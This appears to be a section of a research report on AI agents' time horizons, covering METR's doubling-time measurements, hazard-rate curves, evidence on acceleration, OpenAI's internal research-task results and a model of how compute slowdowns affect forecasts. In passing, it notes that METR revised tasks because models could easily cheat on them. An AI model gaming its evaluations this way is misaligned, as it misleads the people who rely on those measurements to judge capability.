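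Recovery from mistakes may also change how an agent's chance of success declines over the course of a task. Ord noticed that METR's human contractors did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded about 0.4% of the time at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people may be better at repairing earlier mistakes, though mixing the results of stronger and weaker contractors could produce the same pattern.

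In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate for AI agents as well. An analysis by Gus Hamilton had persuaded him. Hamilton fitted a curve with one more parameter, *k*:

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/H_{50})^k}$$

When *k* is one, the failure rate is constant. When *k* is below one, the rate falls as the task goes on, so an agent that has not failed in the first hours is less likely to fail in the next. Hamilton found values around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. For a task four times as long as the 50% horizon, the success rate is 6% if *k* is one, 20% if it is 0.6 and 31% if it is 0.37.

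The smaller *k* is, the more the horizon grows with each reduction in failures. Halving the failure rate throughout a task multiplies the horizon by 2 to the power 1/*k*, which is about 3.2 when *k* is 0.6. If *k* kept falling as models improved, the same steady reduction in failures would produce shorter and shorter doubling times. Hamilton's results show no such fall in *k*. According to Ord, *k* changed little from older models to newer ones, and the horizon grew because the failure rate fell at every stage of a task.

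Hamilton's values might not describe what happens within a task, because some tasks are harder than others of the same length. Suppose an agent's half-life is one hour on half of the tasks and ten hours on the rest. Its failure rate is constant within each task, and its overall 50% horizon is 2.6 hours. If its failure rate were also the same on every task, that horizon would imply a 7% success rate on ten-hour tasks. It actually succeeds on 25% of them, because nearly all its successes at that length are on the easier tasks. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proved that when *k* is below one, curves like METR's and Hamilton's can never rule out a constant or rising failure rate within tasks.

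Repeated attempts at the same task carry more information. Under a constant failure rate, an agent should complete the same one-hour task in two separate runs about as often as it completes a two-hour task once. In METR's data, the strongest models succeed in both runs more often than that. Zhao's estimates for these models correspond to a typical *k* of about 1.9 in the newer data and 2.6 in the older, which would mean that a task's difficulty grows faster than its length. The evidence is fragile, because in the newer data the result is not statistically clear for any of the strongest models when the analysis includes only tasks with measured human times.

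The range of plausible values makes a large difference to what a given reduction in failures achieves:

| *k* | Effect of halving the failure rate on the horizon | Doubling time if the failure rate halves every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 6.5 times as long | 2.6 months |
| 0.6 | 3.2 times as long | 4.2 months |
| 1 | 2 times as long | 7 months |
| 1.9 | 1.4 times as long | 13 months |

Growth is exponential in every row, because *k* stays constant while the failure rate keeps halving. The horizon is also finite in every row. An infinite horizon would require the failure rate to fall so quickly during a task that the agent had at least an even chance of never failing. This cannot happen on Hamilton's curve for any positive *k*, including his value for people.

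Controlled experiments suggest that longer tasks can make individual steps harder. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chains of simple arithmetic in which each answer feeds into the next. Each 24-step chain was the first half of a 48-step chain. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts at the short version, but in only 573 of 800 at the long one. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A second open model showed a larger drop when the chains grew from 48 to 96 steps. These were not agent tasks, but if the same happens in software work, halving the error rate on short tasks will make the horizon less than twice as long.

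Sinha and colleagues found another reason why errors can multiply. They had models keep a running total of numbers looked up in a list, which required no planning or outside knowledge. When the researchers inserted wrong answers into a model's earlier turns, it made more mistakes later, and larger models were no less affected. Models trained to reason before answering largely avoided the problem. The researchers also tested how many steps a model could do in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without such reasoning, while its reasoning counterpart, R1, managed more than 100. By September 2025, GPT-5 could do more than 2,100.

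Removing a weakness like this can lengthen the horizon enormously in a short time, but each weakness can be removed only once. For growth to keep accelerating over the next few years, developers would have to find improvements of that size more and more often, or the remaining errors would have to fall by a larger percentage each year. The error-rate argument gives no reason to expect either. In the long run, falling error rates produce a singularity only if fatal errors disappear completely, which cannot happen if they fall by a constant percentage each year.

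## What the measurements from 2019 to 2026 show

Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon of the leading models doubled about every six and a half months. Among models released since 2024, it has doubled every three to four months. Growing from five hours to a working year of 2,000 hours would take about 4.6 years at the older pace and 2.1 to 2.6 years at the newer one. Forecasts therefore depend on whether the speed-up is real and whether it is still going on.

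### Doubling times by period and task suite

METR kept adding models to its original chart through 2025, which lowered its estimate of the long-run doubling time from 212 days to 196. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the task set from 170 to 228. Researchers added 73 tasks from HCAST, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or models could easily cheat. In November, Kinniment and colleagues introduced much longer and more open-ended tasks and estimated a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months.

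| Task suite | Models included | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 162 to 223 |
| Original | 2023 to 2025 | 165 days | 129 to 211 |
| Original | 2024 to 2025 | 109 days | – |
| January 2026 | 2019 to 2025, with old scores for the three oldest | 196 days | – |
| January 2026 | 2023 to 2025 | 131 days | 107 to 161 |
| January 2026 | 2024 to 2025 | 89 days | – |
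| November 2026 | up to late 2026 | about 110 days | – |

On both older suites, later starting dates give shorter doubling times. The long-run figure of 196 days averages a slow period and a fast one.

Part of the difference between the suites comes from the tasks, which METR thinks differ slightly in difficulty. When METR rescored 14 of its 33 models in January, the horizons of the two 2023 versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. These changes make the trend line steeper, shortening the doubling time between the first GPT-4 in March 2023 and Opus 4.5 in November 2025 from 172 days to 151. METR also changed the software it uses to run the tests, but that had little effect.

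Nor does the second suite confirm the first independently. Zhao counted 155 tasks that appear in both.

Estimates for the most recent period have changed a lot. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that the doubling time was about 135 days for 2025 and 185 for 2024. In January 2026, after adding newer models and rescoring old ones, METR put it at 89 days for the two years together. The November figure of 110 days lies between METR's January figures for models since 2023 and since 2024, so it is no evidence that growth in 2026 was outside the range METR had already measured.

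### One exponential, a change of slope or continuing acceleration

METR's comparison of growth curves, which its measurements page still cites, covers models up to March 2025. An exponential fitted their horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date. But the longest horizon in that comparison was about one hour. Within a year the longest had grown to about 12 hours, and the comparison could not detect any change in growth over that later period.

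In April 2026, the research group Epoch AI ran a broader test in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, comparing eight curves on four measures of capability, including the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon. It fitted each curve to the earlier AI models, checked how well the curve predicted the next six months, then added one more model and repeated the process. A curve that fits noise does badly on this test because it has to predict results it has not been fitted to.

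Two exponential trends, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted METR's horizons most accurately, and a single exponential trend did worse. Reasoning models started with longer horizons and improved two to three times as fast. The result held when Epoch AI filled in values between releases so that developers who released models more often would not seem to be progressing faster. However, several curves with continuing acceleration did nearly as well as the two trends, and Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. The statistician Jonas Moss got a similar result from METR's January data. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, four curves that imply very different futures fitted the past data equally well.

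Later models are a better guide to whether growth is still accelerating. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of one hour in February 2025. Opus 4.5 reached five hours and 20 minutes nine months later, which is a doubling every 113 days. If the endpoint is Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours in February 2026, the doubling time is 97 days. Both are longer than the 89-day doubling time for 2024 and 2025 together, so neither is evidence of further acceleration.

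On the curve where each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, a doubling time of 89 days at the beginning of 2025 would have fallen to about three weeks by November 2026. A straight line fitted to the logarithm of that curve from 2023 onwards would give a doubling time of about 84 days, and a line that started later would give a shorter one. METR's 110 days is longer than either. Slower acceleration is harder to exclude. If each doubling took 3% less time than the last, the doubling time would have fallen only from 89 days to about 69. METR's estimate for 2024 and 2025 moved by the same 20 days when it changed its tasks in January.

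A change of slope around 2024 therefore describes the measured horizons best so far, whatever caused it. But two other measures suggest that progress has since sped up again. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the log-perplexity that OpenAI published for 13 of its models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, in this case code that OpenAI had kept out of training. It fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. METR also found that scores on Anthropic's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

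The perplexity figures don't depend on human completion times or a pass mark, so they avoid the main weaknesses of METR's measure. But nobody has established how much a given fall in log-perplexity adds to a time horizon, and the steeper slope is based only on the few models released since February. If the speed-up is real, it may be too recent to show up in a trend fitted to several years of horizons.

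### The 80% horizon, the ECI and WeirdML

METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace to the 50% horizon, because the 50% and 80% trends have been very similar, but the gap has widened in the last models it measured. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon was four times its 80% horizon. The ratio was about five and a half for GPT-5, whose 80% horizon was only 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*), and around ten for Opus 4.6, whose 80% horizon was a little over an hour. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon doubled roughly every 160 days, compared with 97 for the 50% horizon.

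The AI 2027 forecast used the 80% horizon. A reader replying to tdo pointed out that the scenario's superexponential line was at four hours at the end of 2025. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an 80% horizon of about one hour.

The widening gap may not mean much, because a few failures on easy tasks can produce it, as METR's experiment with Opus 4.6 showed. Moss goes further and argues that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by about a factor of ten.

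The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, does without human times altogether. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. The idea is that a model's expected score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability *C* and the benchmark's difficulty *D*:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

Here *a* measures how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Epoch AI estimates *C* for every model jointly with *a* and *D* for every benchmark, so two models that never took the same test can be compared as long as other models link the tests they took. On the resulting scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

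The ECI can draw on far more tests than METR's measure, but its units mean little by themselves. Nobody can say what an AI gains when its ECI score rises from 150 to 151, while a two-hour horizon refers to tasks that a reader can imagine.

Epoch AI's comparison of curves gave similar results for the ECI and the time horizon. A single straight line fitted to data from the early models onward predicted the ECI poorly, and separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted it best. The same was true of an index built from mathematics benchmarks. All three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so developers can train models by rewarding correct ones.

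WeirdML V2, the fourth measure, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its results best. It gives models unusual machine-learning problems, with five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their recent training at work with these restrictions. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change of slope could easily have been missed. The result gives some reason to doubt that progress has sped up equally across all AI abilities, but it is too weak to cast much doubt on the speed-up in software and mathematics.

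Claiming that AI capability is accelerating requires a scale on which every step is the same size, as one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on a thermometer. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no measure of AI capability has this property, so a small step in a score can be a large step in ability, or the reverse. If he is right, a bend in a chart may come from the scale. Forecasters could still predict the horizon itself, but its faster growth would be weaker evidence that AI in general is progressing faster.

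### An uneven scale

Among METR's tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any more difficult for AI, which is an example of the problem Lewis describes. Nguyen and Fithian found this in October 2026 by fitting a spline, a flexible curve made of joined pieces, to the relation between human time and difficulty. They fitted one curve for all 26 AI systems. On tasks left out of the fitting, the curve predicted success better than the best of METR's straight-line methods on all 12 accuracy measures.

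Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and the new estimates for some of these models fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the methods give nearly the same estimates, so the flat stretch provides little evidence about how long today's horizons are.

It could still have made growth in 2024 look faster than it was. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of five or six minutes, well inside the flat stretch. By December, o1 had reached 39 minutes, beyond that stretch. Even if ability had improved steadily that year, the horizon should have risen in a burst. A trend that starts in 2024 includes this burst, which later models can't repeat.

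This can explain only part of the speed-up. All the growth from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6 was in task horizons above 30 minutes, where difficulty rises at a normal rate, and horizons still doubled about every 97 days.

Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each AI system, which depends on its odds of success at tasks of a given difficulty and needs no conversion into hours. After rescaling, these scores almost match the logarithms of METR's published horizons, and much more closely than their own corrected horizons do. Because METR draws a straight line through the flat stretch, its chart accidentally comes close to plotting ability. The bend in the chart therefore mostly reflects a bend in ability, at least on this scale. A chart of the corrected horizons would exaggerate the burst more than METR's does.

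### Few long tasks and uncertain human times

Measurements above a few hours rest on very little data. The January suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had timed people on only five of them, and researchers estimated the length of the other 26. Timing people is difficult even on shorter tasks, because many attempts fail. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that 61% of human attempts in the whole HCAST collection succeeded, and that only 110 of the 189 tasks had at least one success.

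The extra tasks narrowed the 95% interval for Opus 4.5, whose upper end fell from 4.4 times the central estimate on the old suite to 2.3 times on the new one. But the interval for Opus 4.6 still ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. To locate a 50% horizon, METR needs tasks that a model mostly fails, and the suite had hardly any left. Cotra, who works at METR, counted 19 software engineering tasks in the suite with estimated lengths above eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Measured from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon, the lower end of Opus 4.6's interval implies a doubling time of 144 days over the following year, and the upper end implies 57 days.

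Running the same tasks more often would barely narrow that range, because repeated runs of a task usually end the same way. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of all sets of repeated runs were either all successes or all failures. If each run were an independent draw at the success rate METR's curve gives for tasks of that length, only about 60% would be. To learn much more, METR would need new long tasks.

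With so few tasks, choices in the analysis also affect the estimates more. METR reported that the March 2026 curve-fitting correction alone lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

By May the suite could no longer measure the best models reliably. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's next model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper bound on its abilities. METR judged that the model was roughly on trend, based partly on information from Anthropic. The public chart therefore had no dependable horizon for the best models until the November update, and a further acceleration might have begun during those months.

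Uncertainty about how long tasks take humans affects the estimated growth rate less than the horizons themselves. In November 2026, ErnestScribbler found that allowing for this uncertainty widened the confidence intervals of the models' horizons by 14% but hardly changed the doubling time.

That result does not rule out an error confined to the long tasks. If METR's estimates for tasks of many hours are twice as long as they should be, but its times for one-hour tasks are right, then Opus 4.6 has a horizon of six hours, and the doubling time since Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 134 days instead of 97. An error of that size would not be surprising, because the lengths are guesses, and it could account for much of the apparent speed-up since early 2025. If the estimates are instead too short, growth was faster than it appears.

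The frontier still moved faster than Cotra expected. In January 2026 she forecast a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. Seven weeks later, after Opus 4.6, she raised her guess to more than 100 hours. At METR's latest doubling time of 110 days, a 12-hour horizon in February would reach 100 hours in early January 2027, so her new guess requires only slightly faster growth.

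She also doubts that the measure makes sense much beyond that length. One person debugging a program for an hour has to keep the whole problem in mind, but a project that would take one person several months usually divides into parts that several people can work on at once. Most year-long tasks may just be bundles of shorter ones. Her colleague Tom Cunningham has proposed measuring tasks by the calendar time a large team would need, since extra people can't shorten the work that has to happen in sequence. On that measure, a software project of many person-years might count as a task of a few months or less. Future doubling times could depend on which definition of length researchers adopt.

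### From test tasks to research work

All the doubling times measured so far come from tasks that a computer can score. A computer can't score much of research, because somebody has to decide which question is worth asking or whether a result means anything.

METR's November update included tasks of this kind. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR did rate newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These verbal ratings show some progress but cannot be used to calculate a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

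METR's evaluations of individual models show the same unevenness. In June, Mythos 5 solved tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved before, but on an open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. In September, METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 on only five tasks, including a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments. Claude Mythos 5.2 did well enough on the training contest that METR called it a substantial step above its predecessor Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. METR still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Owen (2026) reached the same conclusion in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, using separate tests at Epoch AI.

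OpenAI has published the most useful figures on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) appeared on 18 November and estimates how often its agents finish research tasks from the company's own staff without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results by length:

| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
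|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October the agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long. The length of task they could do at a given success rate had therefore more than doubled in seven months.

If the two bands represent tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, fitting METR's logistic curve to these success rates gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes for March and about two hours and 15 minutes for October, which implies a doubling time of about five months. The estimate is crude because each curve has only two points, but it suggests that growth carries over to research inside OpenAI, though from a much lower level and somewhat more slowly than on METR's tasks, where the doubling time is 3.6 months.

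The level also depends on the kind of work. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. In September, OpenAI had announced that it had an automated "research intern", which *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Both the announcement and these results can be true, since a system may complete some tasks that take people several days and still fail at more than half of those that take an afternoon.

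The technology writer Ramez Naam used OpenAI's data, and similar data from Google, to argue that the well-known charts are badly misleading. He compared the companies' 80% horizons with METR's, converting ECI scores into METR horizons because METR hadn't measured most of the newest models. For the same models, the METR horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model from any company on 1 September, the conversion gave 26.7 hours, which is 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI (this works out at 12 minutes) and 177 times his estimate for Google (about nine minutes). He also found that the gap was widening.

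One of the three objections Naam answered in an addendum to his essay is that the ECI may be the wrong basis for the comparison, and his critics have a strong case on this point. Opus 4.6 had a measured 80% horizon of a little over an hour in February. To reach 26.7 hours by September, the horizon would have had to double about every 45 days, half the shortest doubling time in METR's tables. At 110 days per doubling, it would have reached about four hours, which is 20 times OpenAI's 12 minutes instead of 133 times.

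Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, whose internal data Naam used. That could explain why the gap is larger for the best model from any company than for OpenAI's and Google's own models. It can't explain the factors of 33 and 41, because those compare results for the same models.

The third objection is that some internal tasks may be impossible. A researcher may give an agent a task that rests on a false assumption or needs access the agent lacks. METR, by contrast, removes faulty tasks from its suite when it finds them. Impossible tasks shorten the measured horizon most at high success rates. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent must complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. The October curve puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes, close to Naam's figure. If 15% of the tasks in each band were impossible, the horizon on the rest would be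 about 33 minutes, and if 30% were, it would be about 77 minutes. Impossible tasks could therefore account for a factor of two to five, much less than a factor of 33.

Familiarity with the work may explain much of the remaining gap. On METR's code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates reflect how long its own researchers would take, a 12-minute internal task could take a METR contractor one to three and a half hours. This difference in familiarity, together with impossible tasks, would be enough to close the gap. In that case, Naam is right that a horizon on METR's tasks greatly overstates the length of job a company can give an agent, but the two sets of figures don't contradict each other.

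His claim that real-world progress is much slower depends on which success rate is used. Between March and October, the 80% horizon barely rose, from 13 to 16 minutes, according to curves fitted to OpenAI's figures, while the 50% horizon more than doubled. The odds of success rose more on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve. The 80% figures are less certain than the 50% figures because they lie far below two hours, the shortest task length in these bands. Researchers may also have given the agents harder work as the agents improved. OpenAI reported in September that agents were taking on increasingly complex tasks. If the tasks within each band also became harder, the success rates understate the growth in both horizons.

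## How growth in compute drives growth in time horizons

Compute grew exponentially throughout the years that METR's original chart covers, so nobody has yet seen how slower compute growth affects time horizons. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates the effect with a simple model. In the model, the growth rate of the horizon is proportional to the growth rate of research compute, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves that of the horizon.

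### The model

*H* is again the time horizon. *C* now stands for training compute alone, *E* for experiment compute, and *A* for the gain from algorithmic progress, so *AC* is effective compute. The horizon depends only on effective compute:

$$H = F(AC)$$

*F* can be any smooth function, so this equation alone doesn't settle how quickly the horizon rises with effective compute.

Algorithmic progress follows an ideas-production equation, which the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to describe how research drives economic growth:

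$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta\,A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Here *δ* is a constant, and *λ* and *β* no longer stand for the failure rates and slopes of earlier formulas. If *λ* is one, doubling the number of experiments doubles the improvement per year. A lower *λ* means the improvement less than doubles, because some experiments duplicate each other. The larger *β* is, the faster ideas get harder to find.

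Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, *δE*^*λ*/*A*^*β*. If *λ* and *β* are both one, a company whose algorithms have become ten times as efficient must run ten times as many experiments to keep improving them by the same percentage each year. Many industries work roughly like this. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research.

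If experiment compute grows at a steady rate, algorithmic progress settles at the pace where the extra experiments exactly offset the growing difficulty:

$$\frac{d\ln A}{dt} = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\cdot\frac{d\ln E}{dt}$$

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimated growth rates for OpenAI that put *λ*/*β* at about 0.95. At that value, fourfold annual growth in experiment compute makes algorithms about 3.7 times as efficient each year.

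With effective compute split into *A* and *C*, the earlier chain-rule equation becomes

$$\frac{d\ln H}{dt} = \gamma\left(\frac{d\ln C}{dt} + \frac{d\ln A}{dt}\right)$$

where *γ* is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. Whitfill and colleagues assume that training and experiment compute grow at the same rate as their total, research compute, or *R* = *C* + *E*. Substituting the steady pace of algorithmic progress then gives their main result:

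$$\frac{d\ln H}{dt} = \gamma\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)\frac{d\ln R}{dt}$$

From 2019 to 2025, the horizon and research compute both grew at roughly constant rates. Under the equation, this is possible only if *γ* was also constant over that period, although in principle it could change as effective compute grows. When *γ* is constant, *H* is proportional to (*AC*)^*γ*, which is a power law. Whitfill and colleagues assume that this power law continues to hold after 2025.

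They estimate *γ* at about 0.454, so doubling the horizon with unchanged algorithms would take 4.6 times as much training compute. If compute for experiments grows in proportion and the experiments improve the algorithms, doubling the horizon takes only about 2.2 times as much research compute.

### What a slowdown does to the doubling time

Suppose research compute grows fourfold a year and the time horizon doubles every four months. Compute then doubles twice a year and the horizon doubles three times, so the horizon doubles 1.5 times for each doubling of compute. If compute growth slows to twofold a year and this ratio holds, the horizon would double every eight months. Growing from five hours to 160 hours would then take 40 months instead of 20.

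Smaller slowdowns in compute growth have a modest effect on the doubling time of time horizons, because the rule uses the logarithm of the annual growth factor. If compute growth fell from fourfold to threefold a year, the doubling time would rise from four months to about five.

The full effect would also take time. When growth in experiments slows, ideas are at first no harder to find than before, so algorithms keep improving faster than the new steady rate. If *λ* is one and experiment compute slows from fourfold to twofold annual growth, algorithmic progress is still a third above its new steady rate after one year and a seventh above it after two. A lower *λ* makes the adjustment slower. Whitfill and colleagues leave out this delay and the months between buying chips and releasing a model trained on them.

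The simplification matters most in a severe slowdown. If research compute stopped growing, the proportional rule implies that the horizon would stop growing too. Under the ideas-production equation, constant experiment compute would still improve algorithms, but by a smaller percentage each year, so the horizon would keep rising more and more slowly.

### Why a power law is plausible

If an AI makes errors at a constant rate per step, the number of steps it can complete is inversely proportional to that rate, as in Sinha and colleagues' formula. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) combines this with the finding that a language model's prediction error falls as a power of training compute. If errors on tasks fall in the same way, the horizon rises as a power of compute.

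This explains the shape of the relation but not its steepness. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving the error takes roughly 90 times as much training compute. That corresponds to a *γ* of about 0.15, a third of the estimate by Whitfill and colleagues. With that *γ*, if training compute grew fourfold a year and algorithms improved 3.5-fold, the horizon would double every 20 months, far more slowly than METR has measured. Errors that ruin a task must therefore fall much faster than errors in predicting text, and no established law describes how fast they fall.

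### The test on Llama and Qwen

The effects of training compute and algorithms are hard to separate in historical data because compute grew and algorithms improved every year. Whitfill and colleagues therefore looked at two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family contains models of several sizes trained with nearly the same methods. If the power law holds, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with the same slope in both families.

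The researchers ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does. They inferred the other horizons from scores on ordinary benchmarks. This gave them 30 data points spanning about four orders of magnitude in compute. They then fitted a single slope to all the points, but gave each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level.

The single slope accounted for 90.6% of the variation within these groups (shared-slope *R*²). However, the trend flattened somewhat among the largest models, which had shorter horizons than the line predicts.

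One possible reason is that Meta trained its 8-, 70- and 405-billion-parameter Llama models on the same body of text, so the largest model had much less text per parameter than the smallest. A developer who balanced model size and text could have reached the same prediction error with less compute. Whitfill and colleagues calculated this smaller amount of compute for every model and repeated the fit, which raised the *R*² to 0.949.

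Some levelling off remained. When they allowed *γ* to fall as compute grows, the fit improved again, to 0.972. An extra parameter always improves a fit, and they don't consider the evidence decisive. But whether *γ* falls matters a lot for forecasts, because if it does, each doubling of the horizon needs a larger multiple of compute than the last.

The test is good evidence that more training compute lengthens horizons when methods stay the same. But it covers only two model families from 2024, neither of which consists of reasoning models, and that is a narrow basis for a *γ* that is supposed to hold for every leading model into the 2030s. The test also provides no evidence about the ideas-production equation, because it deliberately holds algorithms fixed.

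### The forecast from OpenAI's spending

To turn the rule into dates, Whitfill and colleagues needed one company's history of research compute. They chose OpenAI, which has the longest record of both compute and horizons. For 2018 to 2025, they combined OpenAI's tax filings as a non-profit with Epoch AI's estimates, leaving out the compute that serves users. The sources give spending in dollars, so the researchers had to guess which chips OpenAI used, how heavily it used them and what it paid. By these estimates, OpenAI's research compute and horizons grew at nearly the same rate.

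Such a series is rough, and 2024 is an example. According to press reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1 billion on research compute that year, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion for research and arrived at a total of $5 billion. The underlying documents dated from September 2024, so the spending for the last quarter was a projection.

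The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projection through 2030, reported by The Information in September 2025. Whitfill and colleagues assumed that compute per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate, and that growth after 2030 would continue at the pace projected for 2029 to 2030. In this forecast, compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028, then more slowly.

A one-month horizon at 50% then arrives in 2033, compared with 2029 if compute keeps growing at its past rate. The delay is seven years for a one-month horizon at 80%, but only two years for a one-week horizon at 50%.

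Higher thresholds slip more because more of the doublings they require fall after the slowdown. Suppose the horizon doubles every seven months for the next five doublings and every 21 months after that:

| Doublings needed | Months without a slowdown | Months with a slowdown | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28 | 28 | 0 |
| 6 | 42 | 56 | 14 |
| 8 | 56 | 98 | 42 |

Every doubling after the fifth adds 14 months to the delay. An 80% horizon is typically a quarter of the 50% horizon or less, so it takes at least two more doublings to reach the same length. In this example, that adds at least 28 months, not far from the three-year difference between the forecast's delays at 50% and 80%. A one-month horizon also takes about two more doublings to reach than a one-week horizon, which is why it is delayed longer.

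If *γ* falls as compute grows, the delay to the one-week horizon rises from two years to seven. If *γ* rises, as it would if each doubling of task length added less difficulty, the delays become shorter than in the main forecast. Whether growth is superexponential therefore affects how much a compute slowdown would matter, as well as how fast horizons would grow without one.

Whitfill and colleagues present the scenario mainly as an illustration, and OpenAI has since revised its plans. In 2025 it expected to spend up to $19 billion on training in 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion*. By early 2026 it expected to spend $32 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. If the horizon doubles every seven months and grows as fast as compute, a one-off increase of that size brings every later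 milestone forward by only about five months. The forecast depends much more on how fast spending grows after 2028.

### Compute as the only research input

The model's equation for producing ideas includes experiment compute but not researchers. Whitfill and colleagues chose it because it is simple and because compute may be the main bottleneck in AI research. The equation also rules out a software-only singularity by assumption, since no amount of AI labour in the model can improve algorithms without more compute.

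An appendix accounts for human researchers, using a formula in which labour can partly replace compute. With this formula, halving compute growth while staff numbers keep growing cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

That calculation appears to contain a slip, because it gives labour a weight of 0.67 in research and cites Ho and Whitfill, who give that weight to compute. The appendix also puts staff growth at OpenAI at 1.6-fold a year, while Ho and Whitfill estimate about 2.3-fold. If research compute was growing fourfold a year, the combinations of these weights and growth rates give a reduction of 39 to 47%. In the worked example, the doubling time would then lengthen from four months to between six and a half and seven and a half, instead of eight. The slip therefore makes little difference, provided that the formula itself is right.

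How easily labour can replace compute is much less certain. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds that research labour is a strong substitute for compute in its baseline model, but can hardly replace it in an alternative model that accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments. The alternative supports Whitfill and colleagues' assumption, as long as compute is scarcer than labour. If the baseline is closer to the truth, more research labour, including from AI systems, could keep algorithms improving through a compute slowdown.

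A company also benefits from research it didn't pay for. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, a standard component of language models that owes much to work on computer vision. They also note that academic research often inspires OpenAI's work. If OpenAI alone slowed its spending, it could still use ideas from universities and competitors. The proportional rule therefore suits an industry-wide slowdown better than a slowdown at one company.

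### Correlation and cause

Any two quantities that grow exponentially will look proportional on a logarithmic chart. The number of AI researchers and the revenue of AI companies also grew quickly in these years, and either could have produced a similar fit. A period in which compute growth fell sharply and horizon growth fell with it would test the rule, but the record from 2019 to 2025 contains none.

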